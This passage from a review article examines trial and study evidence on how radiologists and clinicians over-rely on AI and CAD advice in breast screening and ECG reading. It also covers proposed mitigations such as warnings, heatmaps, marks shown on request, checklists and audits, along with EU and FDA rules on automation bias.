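| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although press reports described the result as a 12% reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that criterion. Jessie Gommers told readers of Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI was better on this measure.

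The interval cancers in the AI group also seemed less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were over two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). The researchers present these comparisons as descriptive, so they are encouraging but not firm evidence.

The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but should be interpreted carefully. The two groups were almost the same size and the women were assigned at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Readers with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

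Some of the other 65 may be due to chance. The rest presumably grew so slowly that similar cancers went unnoticed for two years in the women screened without AI. Finding them early would help only if they were going to cause harm later. Either way, they raise the measured sensitivity, because each adds one to both the cancers found and the total. Without these 65, the AI group would have had 355 cancers, 82 of them interval cancers, and its sensitivity would have been 77% instead of 80.5%.

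Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, so the gain does not look like the rise in DCIS that accompanied CAD. In the trial's earlier results, the share of women recalled rose only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%, and most of that increase corresponds to the extra cancers.

Screening with AI used about half as many readings as screening with two readers, and did at least as well for patients overall on most measures. The published results do not separate the cancers that the AI rated high from those it rated low, so they do not show how readers behaved when the AI was wrong.

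### How a net benefit can hide harm

An invented example shows how much harm such a result could contain. Take 100 cancers, of which the AI flags 80 and misses 20.

| | Flagged by AI | Missed by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Found by two readers without AI** | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| **Found with AI** | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The totals are close to those in MASAI. Readers find six more cancers with AI, and a programme would be right to prefer it. But they find only half as many of the cancers that the AI misses as they would without it. Ten women benefit from the AI, while four others have cancers missed that two unaided readers would have found.

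This is why the Swedish result and the eye-tracking experiment do not conflict. In the experiment, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and readers did much worse on those with AI than without it. More accurate AI misses a smaller share of cancers, so gains on the rest can easily outweigh the loss. A trial's totals show only the net effect, unless the researchers also break down the results by what the AI showed.

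### What German readers did with AI's mistakes

The PRAIM study in Germany does report some results in that form. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. All had ordinary double reading, but the 119 radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use a viewer with AI. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it.

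The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, and readers could see the tag in their list of cases before opening the images. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. If a reader judged one of these to be normal, the software displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted the reader to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but this increase could also be due to chance.

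The adjustment matters a great deal because readers did not choose between the AI viewer and their usual software at random. Some used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Differences between readers also affected the results. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the direction of that result depends on the statistical model.

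Eisemann and colleagues chose their method after testing it on simulated data, and other versions of the analysis gave similar results. This makes the increase in cancers detected fairly convincing, though less so than a randomised result would be.

Readers rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts that the AI safety net displayed, or just over half. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this may be slightly too strong, because the other reader might have flagged some of them. It is too early to say how many of the rejected alerts were for real cancers.

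The normal tags provide a rough test for omission errors. The AI analysed every mammogram, including those in the control group, where neither reader used the viewer to submit a report. Results for tagged mammograms can therefore be compared between the groups using the study's unadjusted counts.

| Mammograms tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 154,891 | 107,164 |
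| **Women recalled per 1,000** | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| **Biopsies per 10,000** | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| **Cancers found** | 20 | 25 |
| **Cancers found per 10,000** | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among these mammograms instead of 20. Deference to the tag could explain the shortfall of 16. However, the difference is on the border of statistical significance, and different readers contributed to the two groups.

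Readers recalled slightly more women with tagged mammograms, which also does not fit simple reassurance, since readers made less suspicious by the tag should have recalled fewer. The shortfall appears only at the next step, where fewer of the recalled women had a biopsy. Perhaps fewer of them needed one, or perhaps doctors who knew about the tag were more willing to leave a doubtful finding alone.

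Even if deference to the software caused all 16 missed cancers, the 204 found through the safety net would still far outnumber them. The invented example has the same pattern, but the loss here is much smaller.

Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Mammograms that the AI classifies as normal are probably also quicker for a person to read, so the shorter times do not prove that readers were careless. Reading times from the control group would have settled the question, but the software could not record them.

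Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may usefully "exploit automation bias", because a reader who trusts them will recall fewer healthy women. They calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers in the AI group but avoided 1,905 recalls, or about 94 needless recalls for each cancer. At the ratio of 49 to 1 used in the earlier calculation, that would be a good trade-off. But the 20 cancers are only those that readers found. If the tag contributed to readers missing others, the comparison understates the benefit of careful reading.

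Data on interval cancers would help to fill this gap, because a cancer that two readers missed when the software tagged the mammogram as normal may later be diagnosed between screenings. Eisemann and colleagues deferred this analysis to a follow-up of two to three years, and a brief search found no later results. Without those results, PRAIM does not show whether readers with AI, who found more cancers, also missed fewer.

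### Results from other programmes

Results from Denmark's screening programme are consistent with those from Sweden and Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, readers found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.0, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the number of readings fell by a third. False positives rose when the American facilities adopted CAD, and this difference suggests that results depend on the quality of the software and how programmes use it.

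In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two readers. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women. The result was similar to CADET II's, except that the single reader's recalls fell instead of rising. Lehnen (2026) describes another German study, in which AI served as an independent third reader at six sites. The AI could therefore find cancers that both human readers had missed, but it could not reduce their workload.

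*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested how well Google's system reads on its own, using 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service with more than three years of follow-up. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because such a long follow-up includes many cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

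The researchers then ran the system on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. Its scores no longer matched those in the earlier data, and the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. In a working programme, a shift like this could change how often the AI is wrong without readers noticing. Readers who had learned to trust a low score would then be relying on experience that no longer applied.

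The European results may not fully apply to the United States, where radiologists usually read alone and recall more women. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a study that tested AI alone on 26,693 digital mammograms from one American centre. Radiologists had recalled 7.2% of the women, while the AI would have recalled 14% at its higher threshold and 41.8% at its lower one.

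Iris Chen, who led that study, and her colleagues warned that automation bias could lead radiologists to recall many of these women unnecessarily. They worried less about missed cancers, and thought radiologists could probably trust the AI when it rated a mammogram low-risk, because it had missed few cancers and these were mostly small. At least 99.8% of the women it cleared were free of cancer, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because if six women in 1,000 have cancer, software that cleared women at random would be right 99.4% of the time.

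## Ways to make clinicians catch wrong advice

To help clinicians notice more of the software's mistakes, a hospital can change what it tells them about the software, what they see on the screen, or how they check their readings. It can also try to reduce the number of mistakes the software makes. Researchers have run experiments on warnings, explanations, a different way of displaying marks, and checklists. There is less evidence on having clinicians read without the software first, and the findings conflict. Threshold changes and local audits are still only recommendations.

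### Warnings

A warning is easy to add, and is meant to make readers search more thoroughly and give less weight to the prompts. But the early CAD product's labelling already warned readers against dismissing unmarked findings, and some dismissed them anyway.

Psychologists at the University of Warwick tested warnings in three experiments, published in 2023. Each had 40 participants, mostly young adults, who had no training in reading mammograms. They looked for masses that the researchers had pasted onto mammograms of healthy breasts. A red box correctly marked 60% of the masses. Another 20% appeared on images with a box in the wrong place, and the last 20% on images with no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

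Half of the participants read a message about the benefits of CAD, and the other half read a warning. The table compares the warned group's results with the other group's.

| | Warning | Images with a mass | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | False alarms when the box was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | CAD is likely to cause misses if used incorrectly | 50% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
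| **Experiment 2** | The boxes are often incorrect, so ignore them | 50% | Fewer (p = 0.04) | Fewer (p = 0.03) |
| **Experiment 3** | Same as in experiment 2 | 10% | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.005) |

Only the stronger warning worked, and it worked only partly, since participants who read it still made more mistakes when the boxes were wrong. It did not make them miss more of the correctly marked cancers, but that may be because they couldn't fully obey it, as a reader who completely ignored the boxes would get no benefit from them.

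The results are less encouraging for breast screening than for the laboratory task. In the third experiment, where cancers were rarer, the warning did not reduce misses, and cancers are more than ten times rarer still in real screening. The warning also did not significantly affect detection of cancers on images without any box. Readers with CAD did worst on those cancers in the 2004 mammography experiment.

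The comparison group also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warning. In the second and third experiments, that group read an instruction to use the boxes, and no group read a neutral message. Some of the difference may therefore come from encouraging one group rather than warning the other. Participants in the second experiment also spent an average of less than two seconds per image, whereas the screening radiologists in the Dutch-led eye-tracking study took about 30 seconds.

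A hospital could hardly tell radiologists to ignore software it had just bought, and a warning that the software is "often incorrect" would be untrue of a good product. A more realistic warning, which the Warwick experiments did not test, would tell readers how many cancers the software misses and what those cancers tend to look like.

### Explanations and attitudes

Explanations are meant to help the reader decide whether to accept a suggestion. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested explanations and videos intended to change attitudes to AI on 92 radiologists. Each radiologist gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms. They believed a real AI was helping them, but the researchers had written the 30 suggestions and made eight of them wrong.

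In the first part of the study, one group saw only the suggestions and another could also open a heatmap. A third group had the heatmap and a chart of how features such as the patient's age and the shape of the lesion had supposedly influenced the AI. In the second part, everyone had both explanations. Before starting, some radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, and the rest watched no video.

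The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, so they had not simply overlooked them. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

This result conflicts with the later Italian experiment, in which readers made about half as many errors with heatmaps but always saw them last. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided this order problem by randomly assigning radiologists to separate groups. Their heatmaps did not help, even though a senior radiologist had drawn them around the area most likely to be diseased, which may have made them better than those a faulty algorithm would produce.

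But the study may have measured errors in a way that hid a benefit. When the researchers compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the average errors were only 0.06 and 0.05 points on the BI-RADS scale. Since 36% of all decisions were wrong by at least one point, grades that were too high must have cancelled out grades that were too low. If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, a heatmap that reduced both kinds of error would have appeared to do nothing. The groups were also small, with about 13 radiologists in each.

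The evidence on heatmaps is mixed. A better test would assign heatmaps at random and count only the readings where the computer's suggestion was wrong.

Heatmaps added little reading time. The radiologists kept them open for 13% of the reading, or about ten seconds per mammogram, and reading times did not differ significantly between the groups. Rejecting wrong advice may take longer. When radiologists chose the correct category despite a wrong suggestion, they spent 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with an average of 79. Those cases may have been harder, so this does not show that slowing down would help.

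In a simulation with lung scans, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* also found that neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly changed radiologists' assessments. The simulation included only 140 assessments, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Marks that appear only on request

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that hides the software's marks until the reader clicks on a suspicious area. If the software has marked that area, its outline appears with a score for how likely it is to be cancer. Marks elsewhere on the image remain hidden.

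This display is meant to help readers judge what they have found, but it cannot point out anything they have overlooked. The researchers designed it that way because readers often see a cancer but misjudge it, and because false prompts distract them.

Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms took part. They read 120 cases with and without the system. In 40 of these cases, the original screening had missed a cancer. The table shows the share of cancers they located, averaged over false-positive rates of up to 10%.

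| | Unaided | Marks on request | Scores combined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-radiologists** | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| **Radiologists** | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| **All nine readers** | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

When the nine readers could request the computer's marks, they improved significantly overall (p = 0.012). The four radiologists gained much less than the others, and one of them did worse. The radiologists also took about three seconds longer per case.

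The software placed 546 false marks on these mammograms, and the average reader revealed only about half of them. But readers neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 correct marks, which ordinary prompts would have shown them. Such oversights may be more common in practice, because these readers knew roughly how many cases were cancers and had good reason to search carefully.

The display shows the software's marks only where readers click, so they cannot see that a mammogram has no marks and cut their search short for that reason. But if they click on a real cancer and nothing appears, they may conclude that it is harmless. The software missed seven of the 40 cancers, and Samulski and colleagues do not report separately how readers did on those. The study therefore shows that the display improved accuracy overall, but not that it helped readers catch wrong advice.

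In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared computer marks shown on request with ordinary prompts. Twelve readers, nine of them certified screening radiologists, read 200 cases. Their accuracy score rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009), but did not change with ordinary prompts. However, the unaided score came from the readers' first look in the sessions with prompts. They may have relaxed because prompts were coming, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of marks on request.

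Hiding the advice behind a button does not have the same effect if one click reveals the whole answer. The 92 radiologists in the study of explanations also had to click to see the AI's suggestion, which they did in 84% of cases. Their accuracy was still poor when the suggestion was wrong.

The last column of the table shows a more radical alternative. Readers scored each finding without seeing the software's output, so they could not defer to it, and the researchers then took a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's. All four radiologists did better this way than unaided, and three did better than with marks on request, although the overall difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

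This method stops readers from deferring to the software, but the software's errors can still do harm. When the software misses a cancer, it contributes a score of zero, which lowers the combined score however sure the reader was. The researchers also doubted that clinics would readily accept the method.

### Checklists for reading ECGs

A checklist is used later, once the doctor has reached a diagnosis and is deciding whether to keep it. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 cardiology residents to interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then check their answers. For half of the ECGs, the residents had to go through the heart's rate, rhythm and axis (the overall direction of its electrical activity), then look for thickened heart muscle, ischaemia and abnormal intervals. For the other half, they were told only to check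 their interpretation.

| | Checklist | Simple instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors corrected per ECG** | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| **Checking time** | 32 s | 21 s |
| **Share of the 12 leads looked at** | 65% | 55% |

The checklist led to roughly one extra correction for every four ECGs. It added 11 seconds per ECG, or about 48 seconds per extra correction, which seems worth the time when some of the errors involved heart attacks or dangerous heart rhythms. But the residents had made an average of 1.5 errors per ECG, so most of their errors remained after the check. The researchers also acknowledge that the extra time could explain the benefit.

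In *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research*, Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues (2025) rated the experiment as having a moderate risk of bias. They described the results of teaching with checklists or recordings of experts' eye movements as mixed but promising, and noted that checklists can burden beginners.

The residents checked their own interpretations, not a computer's, so the experiment does not show that a checklist protects against wrong computer advice. A checklist might help with some errors, such as a wrong printout of "atrial fibrillation", because a doctor who has to identify the rhythm before accepting the printout has a reason to look for P waves. It would probably help less when pericarditis is mistaken for a heart attack, because the doctor could look at the raised ST segment again and still misinterpret it.

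Doctors would also need to look at the tracing again. Sibbald and colleagues cite a study of heart examinations on a simulator, in which a checklist helped doctors when they could examine the simulator again but not when they went through the items from memory.

The computer could also print several diagnoses for the doctor to choose from, but the Brno experiment did not test lists that left out the right answer.

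### Recording an unaided reading first

Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the images unaided and write down their impression before seeing the AI's advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they also recommend teaching radiologists how AI commonly fails, using cases where its result differed from the reader's. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for training and standard reading procedures, but Pesapane co-wrote it, so it is not independent support.

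It is unclear whether clinicians defer less to the computer when they make their own reading before seeing its advice. The timing of the advice made almost no difference in the Italian experiment, but in a separate experiment by the Warwick laboratory, people missed fewer cancers when prompts appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the prompts and mammogram appeared together.

Conti and colleagues report that radiologists in the MASAI trial read each examination before seeing the AI's marks. This shows that a large programme can use the procedure and get good results, but the trial had no group that saw the marks from the start. Gommers told AuntMinnie in 2025 that her group was running more experiments on when to present the AI's advice.

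Even if writing down the first impression did not change the reader's decision, it would let a hospital count how often readers abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the advice. The main drawback is time. If the extra step took ten seconds, it would add about 28 hours of reading for every 10,000 women.

### How many prompts to show

Lowering the score needed to display a prompt leaves fewer cancers unmarked, so fewer missing prompts can mislead readers. It also puts more prompts on harmless tissue, which readers must then examine, and they may recall some of these women for further tests.

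Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and lowers the threshold. The software now marks 90% of the cancers instead of 80%, and another 10% of the 9,940 healthy women have a prompt. The effects would be:

- six fewer unmarked cancers, of which readers would find 6 × 0.32 = 1.9 more, using the loss of 32 percentage points that Taib's group measured
- 994 more healthy women with a prompt, which would mean about 10 extra recalls if a prompt raised the chance of recall by one percentage point, or 50 if it raised it by five
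- about 83 more minutes of reading, if each of those mammograms took five seconds longer

At the earlier ratio of 49 needless recalls to one missed cancer, finding 1.9 more cancers would justify up to 93 extra recalls. The lower threshold would therefore be worthwhile in this example, but the figures for its effects are invented, except for the 32 points.

Some evidence suggests that more prompts lead to more recalls. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to recall a case that had a prompt, whether or not the woman had cancer. Some of those cases may have looked suspicious even without the prompt. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, all 19 radiologists recalled more of the women without cancer when they used CAD. Neither result comes from comparing two thresholds, so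 Taib's group inferred its recommendation to set thresholds with missed cancers in mind from how readers behaved at a single threshold.

Changing the threshold may also change how readers respond. They might dismiss prompts more readily if more of them were false, or trust an unmarked mammogram more.

Readers could find it easier to tolerate the extra false marks from a low threshold if the computer showed marks only on request. Samulski and colleagues allowed an average of two false marks per image, compared with about 0.5 in ordinary prompting systems for masses. A standard four-image examination would therefore average eight false marks instead of about two, but readers see only the ones they click on.

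### Local checks after an update

An audit can show a hospital that its software has started making more errors, though it does not make readers better at catching them. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, who advises each institution to regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. British researchers had a similar problem when they moved from old mammograms to new ones and had to reset their AI's threshold.

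After an AI update, a hospital could run the new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes and compare its marks with the old version's. This would not reveal the effect of a new mammography machine, because the stored images came from the old one. Measuring that effect requires new images, and few of those will show cancer. A centre that screens 10,000 women a year would have about 15 cancers after three months. If the software marked 12 of them instead of the expected 13 or 14, the difference could easily be due to chance.

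The share of all mammograms that the software marks would reveal a change sooner. If that share rose from its usual 10% to 15%, a sample of 1,000 mammograms would contain about 150 marked ones instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. The hospital would then know that something had changed, but not whether the software was missing more cancers.

Clauser's proposal is sensible, but researchers have not shown that it reduces readers' errors. It also requires staff time and a set of local cases with reliable outcomes, which a small hospital may struggle to assemble.

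### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

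These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027 for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, which include most diagnostic software. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the date to 2 August 2028.

The article requires support for awareness of automation bias but doesn't require proof that clinicians catch more errors. In the first Warwick experiment, a mild warning to participants that CAD could make them miss cancers had no measurable effect. A manufacturer might therefore satisfy this part of the article with instructions or training that do little to change how clinicians read.

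In the United States, the FDA warned in its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when the user has little time. A revised version, issued in January 2026, is more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation. Mammography and ECG software remains regulated, because US law still treats software that analyses medical images or signals as a medical device. FDA guidance is not binding, so it does not impose a duty like the one in Article 14.
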